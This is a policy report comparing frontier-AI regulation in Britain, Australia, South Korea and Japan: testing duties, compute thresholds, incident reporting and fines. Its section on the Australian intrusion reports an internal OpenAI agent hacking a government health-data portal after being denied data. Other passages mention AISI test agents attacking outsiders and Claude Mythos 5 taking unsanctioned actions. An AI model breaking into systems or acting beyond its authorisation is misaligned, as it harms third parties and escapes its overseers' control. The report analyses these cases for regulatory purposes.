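Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but no such bill has followed. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The next month, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave an assurance that AISI would keep its early access, but this still depended on the companies' agreement.

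Prime Minister Andy Burnham has focused on diplomacy instead. In September he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global agreement on AI, and he presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the Commons committees. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out these guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have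 confidence that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts is the most relevant to testing, but so far Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A G20 compact would probably not change this by itself, because the group's agreements are political commitments. Each government would still need its own law or its own arrangement with the companies.

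Even a political agreement will be difficult. Burnham has very little time to reconcile American reservations, China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

Business Quarter reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated British bill. There is a reasonable case for that order, because common standards would spare developers a different test in every country and give them less reason to leave Britain out of a launch. But British law would then have to wait for governments that may not want any rules. AISI gave a reason not to wait long in a letter that Burnham asked it to publish the same day. It warned that current safety methods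 have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

In the meantime, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill might affect an American developer's data centre in Britain, but it is mainly about protecting the targets of attacks and would not give AISI access to a model that could carry one out.

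### What a testing duty would need

A British testing law would have to specify which models it covers. A threshold based on computing used in training is easy to apply, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to build stronger models with less computing. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities fits the law's purpose better, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies. Parliament could combine the two by using the computing threshold to decide which models need a preliminary test.

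The law would also have to specify when the duty begins. If it began only when a company offered a model to British customers, it would miss models that developers use internally, and the summer's breaches began in developers' own testing environments. A duty on the company that covered its most capable models from the time it started using them would include internal use, but regulators in London would find compliance much harder to check.

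The penalty for refusing a test would need to outweigh what the company could gain by skipping it. Parliament could copy the fines in the Online Safety Act, which would be easier to collect from the large developers than Ofcom's fines on 4chan because those developers have offices in London. It could also make individuals liable. The Crime and Policing Act already makes people criminally liable if they fail to comply with its duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours. Companies would take a similar rule for testing seriously, but it might punish a manager in London for a decision that executives had made in San Francisco.

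Fines come too late if a dangerous model is already on sale, so the government would also need the power to delay a model's release in Britain. It could forbid the developer to offer the model to British customers until AISI had finished testing it, but it could not stop a launch in the United States. The developer would have to choose between holding the model back everywhere and launching it only outside Britain.

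That choice would depend largely on the length of the delay. A developer might accept a fixed wait of 30 days to keep a single launch date, especially if AISI could begin early. It would have more reason to launch without Britain if the wait had no limit. Attackers abroad could then use the model before British hospitals and banks could use it to defend themselves.

The law would also need to define access. A right to test a model is worth little if the developer can satisfy it with the customer version and a few days' notice, so the law would have to guarantee access as good as the best AISI gets now. After AISI's own test agents attacked outsiders in July, developers could reasonably ask for the law to include security conditions for the tester too.

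### Would compulsion secure access or reduce candour?

One argument for a legal requirement is that AISI did not see some models in time, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can withhold the model that worries it most, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its reason was innocent. A duty on every frontier developer would also help those that want to cooperate, because waiting for a test would no longer put them behind rivals that didn't wait.

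Opponents can reply that the companies already give AISI things a statute would probably not list, often much earlier than it would require. If testing became a legal duty, company lawyers might insist on handing over only what the law specifies, and not until the last permitted day. Engineers might also hesitate to record a suspected weakness if a regulator could later use the record against the company. Work on safeguards would suffer most, because early access has mattered most there.

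Ofcom's case against X offers some evidence for both arguments. Ofcom used its formal powers to gather extensive information, but it had to follow a slow legal process that gives the company a full chance to respond. Yet X fixed its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised the fault, without an order or a fine. Ofcom's powers evidently did not prevent an informal fix, and they may well have made X act faster. But an age check is far simpler than a frontier model, and X had to disclose less to fix it than OpenAI disclosed to AISI.

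Parliament could limit the loss of candour by separating the testers from the people who impose penalties. Britain's air accident investigators work in a similar way. They have legal powers to obtain evidence, but their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. AISI could continue to receive prototypes and internal guidance in confidence while another body, perhaps Ofcom, enforced a narrow duty to submit finished models. The separation would be hard to maintain if AISI learned something in confidence that justified stopping a launch.

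The gains from a narrow duty would probably outweigh the losses. Developers would still want AISI's expertise and its links to the intelligence agencies, so they would have reason to offer more than the legal minimum. A broad duty that also prescribed companies' day-to-day work with AISI would put more of the current cooperation at risk.

### The OpenAI intrusion in Australia

Australia's government committed to legislation after an AI agent broke into a government system. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme.

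Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The internal OpenAI agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It got the portal's server to carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the intrusion as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

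OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company did not contact Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September. That was at least 29 days after the team recorded the incident and nearly 12 weeks after the intrusion.

OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". It disclosed that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Its review had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. It offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence.

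The government was slow as well. Services Australia's security team noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later that month. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government promptly and work with it (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

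### Australia's plan for a regulator

By 25 September the Australian government was considering compulsory incident reports, as part of laws that could start in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a fuller plan, in which a new AI safety regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia and could impose financial penalties (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

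Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and rapidly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that third parties would evaluate developers' models, and that developers would have to make continuing disclosures about their safety and security frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage risk.

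Much of this is safety practice, because a developer cannot secure its training systems for Australian users alone. The plan would also apply to companies operating in Australia at every stage of development, so unlike a duty that begins at release, it could cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

A reporting rule would have dealt with only part of the delay in that case. It could have obliged OpenAI to notify the government soon after the security team recorded the intrusion, instead of waiting until September, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. To get such intrusions noticed sooner, the regulator would have to require better monitoring under the duties on security and risk management. The government would also need a staffed office to receive urgent reports, since this one sat unread in a public inbox.

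The plan would give Australia power over developers before it has experience of testing on AISI's scale. Burnham has said he is opening AISI's expertise to other countries. An Australian regulator could perhaps require an evaluation and accept one from AISI, which would give the British testers some indirect legal backing. Otherwise it would need to build its own institute or rely on private evaluators, in which case the law would have to prevent developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

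Australia has not yet settled the details that will decide how strong its law is. The government has not announced how large the penalties will be. Its documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which is too vague for a company to know whether it is covered. The bill must also set a deadline for incident reports and decide whether a bad evaluation result can delay a launch. A developer that finds the terms too burdensome could leave the Australian market, but its AI agents could still reach Australian websites.

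Criminal law might cover a company that has no business in the country, but it is unclear whether the Medicare intrusion broke any Australian law. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and here the software appears to have chosen the target and the method itself. A government inquiry into the intrusion recommended that ministers consider changing the criminal law, and Albanese has accepted all its recommendations.

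## Does South Korea's AI Basic Act bind American frontier models?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, unlike British law, requires developers to manage the dangers of their most powerful models. It applies to American companies that serve Koreans. But the duty covers only models that meet all three of its conditions, and many leading models may not meet the first. The largest fine is about $21,000.

### The dates of the Act and its decree

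The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. It took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act sets the duties but leaves many of the numbers to an enforcement decree, which the government can change without a vote in the Assembly. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers both and also issues binding notices and non-binding guidelines.

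The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms that the Act and the decree took effect together on 22 January 2026. Some accounts date the decree to July 2026, but they confuse it with a later amendment. The official English contents page from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists a separate amending law, promulgated on 20 January 2026. Some of its provisions took effect two days later and the rest on 21 July, along with changes to the decree. Those changes mostly promote the AI industry through public purchasing, subsidies, research institutes and start-up funding, according to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

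### Companies and conduct abroad

Article 4 codifies the effects doctrine by applying the Act to conduct outside South Korea that affects the Korean market or users there. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026) concludes in a column, *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, that the Act covers a foreign company that offers a Korean-language service or earns revenue from Korean users, even if its servers and offices are elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have customers in South Korea, so the Act fairly clearly applies to their services there.

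It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that Koreans do not use. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Korean hospital's computer systems, the hospital might not use any of the company's products. The government would then have to argue that the attack affected the Korean market.

The Act also places its duties on "AI business operators", which are companies that develop and provide AI or use another company's AI to provide their own products (Lee Kwang-wook, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, 2026). A company does not become an operator merely because its employees summarise documents with a chatbot.

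*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won raised a problem with the word "provide" at a seminar in November. Kang warned that a bank could assess loan applicants with its own model and then argue that it provides loans, not AI. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say it was correct.

A similar problem could arise with frontier models. OpenAI is an operator because it provides ChatGPT, but an internal model may never reach a customer. The safety duty covers a model's whole life cycle, so it should include work done before release on a model the company later sells. It is uncertain whether the duty also covers a model the company never sells. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a similar intrusion in Seoul would test whether the duty applies.

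### What the Act requires

Article 32 requires developers of covered models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the science minister. These requirements affect a developer's general safety practice, because it cannot assess a model for Korean users alone when users elsewhere get the same weights.

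Article 32 requires the developer to send the minister a document, but does not require it to let outsiders test the model or to wait for approval before releasing it. The ministry would therefore have less access to a covered model than AISI has had to some American models under voluntary arrangements.

The Act sets separate duties for high-impact AI, meaning systems that operate in certain sensitive fields and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loans, public services and the assessment of school pupils. A system's size does not matter, so a small hiring program can qualify even if a very large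 general-purpose model does not.

Operators of high-impact AI must give users a meaningful explanation of the AI's results and the main criteria behind them, and a summary of the training data. They must also have a plan to protect users, arrange human supervision and document their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Before putting the AI into a product, they must make efforts to assess its effect on fundamental rights, which is a weaker duty than having to complete an assessment.

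These duties mostly concern particular uses of AI in South Korea, so they mainly regulate local market conduct, even though some have "safety" in their titles. If a Korean hospital group builds a diagnostic service on Claude, the service's provider can have a doctor check the results without any change to Claude. The provider may need information from Anthropic to summarize the training data, but Anthropic can supply it without retraining the model.

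The Act's labelling rules require companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and to mark generated material as AI-generated. The mark can be visible to people or readable by machines, but realistic artificial sounds, images and videos need a clearer notice. A company can add these labels for Korean users only.

A large foreign operator without an address or place of business in South Korea must also appoint a domestic representative under Article 36. The representative submits the results of the safety work, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its measures for high-impact systems, for example by checking that its documents are accurate and up to date. Lee Su-kyung notes that if the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the violation as the company's own.

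| Duty | Could a developer comply for South Korea alone? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident monitoring (Article 32) | Not in any practical way, because the model is shared | Safety practice |
| Explanation, supervision and user protection for high-impact AI (Articles 33–35) | Usually, within the Korean product | Mainly local market conduct |
| Notices and labels (Article 31) | Yes | Local market conduct |
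| Domestic representative (Article 36) | Yes | Local market conduct |

One product can fall under two of these sets of duties. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact. A frontier model that decides on medical treatment could be an example.

### The three conditions for the safety duty

The decree limits Article 32 to systems that meet all of the following conditions:

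1. The developer used at least 10^26 FLOPs in total to train the system.
2. The system uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Kim (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that these conditions still applied in mid-November 2026. The first is a total number of operations. The Stimson Center gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed rather than the amount of training.

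South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's. A model that exceeds the EU's threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but a developer whose model exceeds South Korea's has the duty only if the model also meets the other two conditions. If the model falls below South Korea's threshold, the duty doesn't apply, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

This could exclude some of the best models in the world. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

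Article 32 might not cover Claude Mythos 5, even though the model took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests. Mythos 5 very probably meets the condition on advanced technology, and there is a good argument that it meets the condition on risk. But Article 32 would not apply if Anthropic had used only 9 × 10^25 operations to train it, and Kaplan's statement about "most" models does not establish whether Mythos 5 meets the compute threshold.

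GPT-6 Astra is also clearly an advanced model, and the ministry might reasonably consider it a serious risk because of its attacks in AISI's simulations. But OpenAI does not normally publish its leading models' training compute, so outsiders cannot complete the test. The same is true of Google's Gemini 4.

When the Act took effect in January, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Officials nevertheless presented the duty as the world's first. The ministry does not appear to have named a covered model since, although developers have released several generations of models.

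### How to count the operations

The developer is the first to count a model's training compute and judge whether Article 32 applies. The article covers any model that meets its conditions, without the ministry having to designate it, and the developer holds the training records. The ministry could ask for those records in an investigation, but only if it already suspected a problem. A developer that miscounted, or interpreted the rules in its own favour, might never be challenged.

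The ministry has proposed more detailed counting rules in a 2026 draft notice on Article 32. The fullest public discussion of the draft is in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), which the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group, submitted in August. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, so it has an interest in narrow rules, but the submission quotes the draft's important passages.

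Under the draft, the total covers all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a task. The company may leave out computation that "made no substantial contribution" to improving the model's capabilities, but the draft does not define "substantial contribution."

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the main training run, 2 × 10^25 for later reasoning training, and 1.5 × 10^25 to prepare data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If the developer decides that a third of the data preparation did little for the finished model, it can subtract 0.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to exactly 10^26. A slightly larger subtraction would remove the model from the law.

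Such judgments matter more than they did a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the main training run, or pre-training, used to account for 90–99% of total computing. Developers now get much of a model's ability from other methods, such as generating artificial training data or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. These methods can take a lot of computing, and many rules are unclear about whether it counts.

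Distillation could create a particularly large gap. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and use its answers to train a smaller model with 4 × 10^25 operations. Koreans would use the smaller model, which would be well below the threshold if only its own training counted but well above it if the larger model's training counted too. The draft refers to all training-related computation, which might include the larger model's training, but a company could dispute that.

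A model can also cross the threshold after it leaves the developer. If another company makes a "substantial modification" that brings a model within Article 32, the draft would give that company all the duties. BSA objects that a company fine-tuning someone else's model cannot inspect the original training data or test results. It wants the duties limited to the risks the modification creates.

BSA's proposal would be fairer to the modifying company. But if the original model was below the threshold, nobody would have to assess the modified model under Article 32. This problem may be rare, because few customers could afford enough fine-tuning to cross the 10^26 threshold unless the original was already close to it.

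### Reporting incidents within 24 hours

The draft notice would also set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. An operator would have to send the ministry a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident, and a report on its initial response within seven days of that first report. A final report, due within 15 days, would cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat.

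A developer needs good monitoring and people ready to investigate to meet these deadlines, so the rule would concern safety practice. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion would violate the Korean draft if the draft covered both the incident and the model.

The event itself might not count as an incident under the draft, which defines one as a case in which a malfunction or similar cause leads to serious harm to public safety or makes a "risk" real. A risk concerns a person's life, body or fundamental rights, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that its agent had reached personal information. The attempts that people stopped during AISI's July test might also fall outside the definition, because they caused no real harm. A regulator would learn a lot from near misses like these, but the draft does not clearly require companies to report them.

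BSA, by contrast, argues that the reporting rule is too broad. Fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation, it says, so companies might have to report minor errors. It wants the rule to name specific harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and the reporting period to begin only when the company has confirmed that a reportable incident occurred.

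BSA's request for clearer definitions is sound, but counting the deadline from confirmation would give a company a reason to investigate slowly. BSA also argues that 24 hours is inconsistent with the EU's periods, which it cites as 2 to 15 days, but those come from the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, not its separate rules for general-purpose models. BSA is more persuasive about the final report, since a company may need more than 15 days to trace a complicated failure.

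### Investigations, orders and fines

The ministry can investigate when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. Officials can demand documents and inspect business premises, and if they confirm a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Inspectors cannot search a developer's offices in San Francisco, so an investigation of how it trained a model would depend mainly on what the company sent to Seoul.

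A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won. A developer that neglects its safety duty therefore faces no immediate fine, because the ministry must first find the violation and issue an order. The ministry can fine violations of two simpler duties directly. Failing to tell users that a product uses AI can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000 according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Lee Su-kyung reports that the decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a required representative at 20 million won, whether it is the company's first violation or its third.

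These amounts are tiny for a frontier developer. Annual revenue of 1 trillion won, roughly $700 million, is one trigger for a foreign company's duty to appoint a representative. A company with that revenue earns 30 million won in about 16 minutes. Google's parent company, Alphabet, with 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, earns it in around two seconds. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be 30 billion won for the company with revenue of 1 trillion, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

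The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it is holding back fines and limiting investigations to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. It has instead published guidelines and set up a help desk, according to the International Trade Administration. The period could end as early as 22 January 2027, but the ministry may extend it.

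A fine this small could still have some effect through bad publicity and lost government contracts, but a company willing to accept the publicity could treat the fine as a minor expense. The Act does not include the British power to ask a court to block a service, so the ministry can do little more if the company pays and changes nothing.

### Which companies have appointed a representative

The duty to appoint a representative is the clearest test so far of whether American developers comply with the Act. It does not depend on a secret compute figure or on anyone's assessment of a model's dangers. The decree requires a foreign operator to appoint one if it meets any of these conditions:

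- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won, or about $7 million.
- It had an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year.
- It has received a fine for ignoring a corrective order under the Act.

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, Anthropic was the only company that had both appointed a representative and completed the notification. Google had filed an application and was adding to it, and OpenAI had not finished the process. These details come from ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (2026), the most recent detailed account of who had complied. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late and urge them to file.

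Some people in the industry said the companies may not have considered a formal appointment urgent, because they had been discussing the Act with the ministry since before it took effect and some were also taking part in talks on reforming it. Others suggested that some companies were delaying because the Assembly might change the requirements.

Neither explanation shows that the companies reject South Korea's authority, and OpenAI's delay is very different from 4chan's refusal to recognise Ofcom. But notification requires little more than a name, an address, a phone number and an email address, which the company must also publish online. A developer that leaves this unfinished for months gives the ministry reason to doubt that it would quickly deliver a long report on dangerous capabilities.

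It is also somewhat unclear which companies need a representative. The Act refers to operators without an address or place of business in South Korea, but several American developers have subsidiaries there. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service. If the foreign parent runs it, the company may need a representative despite having a subsidiary. The official described the representative as a link between the government and the foreign head office.

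Companies can keep that link weak, as some did under South Korea's privacy law, which has a similar scheme. When the privacy regulator checked foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, it found that 16 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another separate company instead of the subsidiary. The regulator recommended that they switch to their subsidiaries, and the amended privacy law now requires this.

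A bill that the lawmaker Cho In-cheol and others introduced in May 2026 would add some of this to the AI Basic Act. Companies would have to give priority to a Korean subsidiary when choosing a representative, notify the ministry of changes, and name a contact person whom officials could always reach. A subsidiary with its own staff and property would give the ministry more leverage over the company than a law firm does. The bill would not give the representative the power to change how the parent company trains or tests a model.

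### Complaints from both sides

Industry groups began objecting before the decree was final. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, raised concerns about transparency, the classification of high-impact systems and impact assessments, and asked for a moratorium to give companies more time (CCIA, 2025). The government kept the decree largely as drafted but promised to apply it flexibly, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period gave companies much of the extra time that industry had sought.

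The most substantial objection is to the compute threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that compute predicts risk poorly and that the Assembly should remove the threshold from Article 32. ITIF wants South Korea's AI safety institute to test models after deployment, watch for failures in sensitive fields and publish its findings.

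Kaplan's figures support the first half of this argument, because they show that a developer can build leading models below the threshold, but they do not support relying only on tests after deployment. Someone may already have misused a model by the time an institute examines it, and the summer's intrusions came from agents that were not ordinary public products. A lower threshold and tests before release would together fix more of the problem, though they would also cover more companies.

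BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice altogether. In March 2026 the ministry had set up a working group from industry, universities and civil society to review the Act. The group is due to consider whether compute is still a suitable test and whether the duty should apply to models or to the systems built from them. BSA argues that companies would waste money preparing for rules that the ministry might soon replace. The concern is fair, but waiting would leave Article 32 without detailed instructions for longer, and BSA's members would benefit from the delay.

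Civil society groups made the opposite complaint about the draft decree. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) records that they called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and objected that its definition of the AI subject to safety duties was far too narrow. The government itself believed in January that no model met the criteria, which considerably strengthens the complaint as it applies to frontier models.

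The ministry may also lack the means to check what companies submit. Park (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the government planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure the following year, but less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust. The figures came from ministry data that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained. A developer's safety report could run to hundreds of pages, and officials need technical staff to judge the quality of the tests behind it.

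### Proposals to change the law

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to Ahn (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would relax the labelling rules, for instance by exempting simple edits such as colour correction. One bill, from Kim Hyun and other lawmakers, would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

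A bill from Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues would affect frontier developers most. It would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors consider the present law inadequate for such models. If designation did not depend on training compute, the government could cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Officials would still need evidence of the danger, which for an American model might have to come from the developer or a foreign tester such as AISI.

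The government has shown less interest in stricter rules. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) reports that in September the ministry was revising its guidelines to make the criteria for high-impact AI more concrete, and that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, stressed responsible development over slowing down. In November Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, promised to make the Act the basis for future AI legislation across ministries so that companies could predict their legal obligations, according to the Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026). The government also has to consider American trade pressure before it imposes stricter requirements on American companies.

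The threshold would be easier to change, because it is set in the decree, which the government can amend itself. The 30 million won limit on fines is in the Act, so only the Assembly can raise it. If the government lowered only the threshold, more American models would fall under the safety duty, but their developers would risk no more than they do now by ignoring it.

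## What can Japan obtain from US developers without penalties?

Japan's AI law has no fines, not even small ones like South Korea's. The government can study AI companies, advise them and ask for their help, and it has made requests of OpenAI, X and Anthropic. The government has gained access to one important model, but there is no public evidence that a Japanese request has changed how an American developer tests or secures its models.

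### Duties and powers in the AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of it directs the government to support research, computing facilities, education and the use of AI. It also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet and is chaired by the prime minister.

Three articles matter most to a developer, according to the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025):

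- Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business. They must cooperate with the measures that national and local government take under the Act.
- Article 16 tells the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and consider how to respond. It then gives companies guidance and advice, or takes "other necessary measures".
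- Article 25 lets the Headquarters ask companies for cooperation when it finds this particularly necessary.

The Act sets no penalty for a company that ignores its duty to cooperate. Officials can ask a developer for documents, but the Act doesn't let them demand documents or inspect an office. South Korea's ministry can do both. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) advises companies to be wary of the phrase "other necessary measures" because its scope is unclear. The phrase probably couldn't support a fine or a ban, though, since Japanese officials need a specific legal basis to impose either.

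The Act has no clause on naming uncooperative companies, and lawyers describe the government's power to do so differently. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* states that the government may publish a company's name when it considers this necessary. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) reports that naming came up in policy discussions but that no formal mechanism exists. Ministers still named both OpenAI and X when they told reporters about their requests to the companies. A formal mechanism could add an official finding that a company had refused to cooperate, and give the company a chance to respond first.

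### Foreign companies

In February 2025 a government study group recommended treating foreign and domestic companies alike. Its interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025), noted that foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan, and that a law covering only Japanese companies could disadvantage them. The group wanted the government to consider a rule that expressly covered foreign companies, and suggested that officials could approach these companies through their Japanese branches or representatives.

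The Act contains no such rule. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* points out that the Act does not define its territorial scope or distinguish between domestic and foreign companies. Chambers reports that debate in the Diet, Japan's parliament, made clear that the government expects the Act to apply to foreign companies. The Headquarters' December 2025 guidelines cover overseas companies that provide or use AI in Japan.

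OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are therefore very probably covered when they serve Japanese customers. The gap in the text matters less because the Act has no penalties. 4chan went to court because it faced fines from Ofcom, but a company that objects to a Japanese request can ignore it. The Act also doesn't require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, so officials may have no one in Japan to press for a reply.

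### What the guidelines ask of developers and service providers

Two sets of guidelines add detail to the Act, and neither is legally binding. The communications and economy ministries published the older set, the AI Guidelines for Business, in April 2024, before the Act existed, and released version 1.2 in March 2026. The Headquarters issued the other set under Article 13 of the Act on 19 December 2025.

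The AI Guidelines for Business give different tasks to developers, to providers who build AI into a service, and to business users. Under the original version, according to Oh-Ebashi, developers should make sure their data is accurate and analyse it for bias, providers should be open about how their services work and take responsibility for them, and users should use AI properly and educate their staff. Developers should also check training data for personal and confidential information, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

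The December guidelines cover every stage of AI, from research to everyday use. Clifford Chance's summary lists measures for researchers and businesses together, but some fall mainly to whoever builds the model. These include assessing and reducing the risk that people will use it illegally, dealing with unintended behaviour, and being able to explain where the training data came from. A developer that took these measures seriously would improve its safety practice.

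Other measures suit companies that offer a service. These companies should warn users against misuse and give them somewhere to send questions. They could also show the web pages an answer relies on. A company can do all of this only for Japanese users.

The December guidelines set no mandatory standards and don't define what makes AI development "appropriate". They refer companies to existing international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI within an organisation. A frontier developer with a risk framework could reasonably conclude that it already complies, and change nothing.

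This looseness avoids one problem with South Korea's law, because Japan's guidelines can apply to a dangerous model of any size, although they cannot make its developer act. The study group observed that developers were building high-performing models without relying on scale, and questioned whether training compute or user numbers were the right basis for regulation.

In December 2025 the government also published a draft code on intellectual property for generative AI businesses. The code would ask companies to state on their websites how they follow each principle or why they do not, White & Case reports. It would also ask them to outline the kinds of data they used for training. The code would have no fines either, but the published explanations would let outsiders see which companies do not follow a principle.

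### Why companies follow administrative guidance

Administrative guidance is a request from officials, without a formal order, that a company do or stop doing something. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials from treating a company worse for refusing. Inoue and Kamata (2025) explain in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* that Japanese governments have nevertheless often preferred guidance to punishment.

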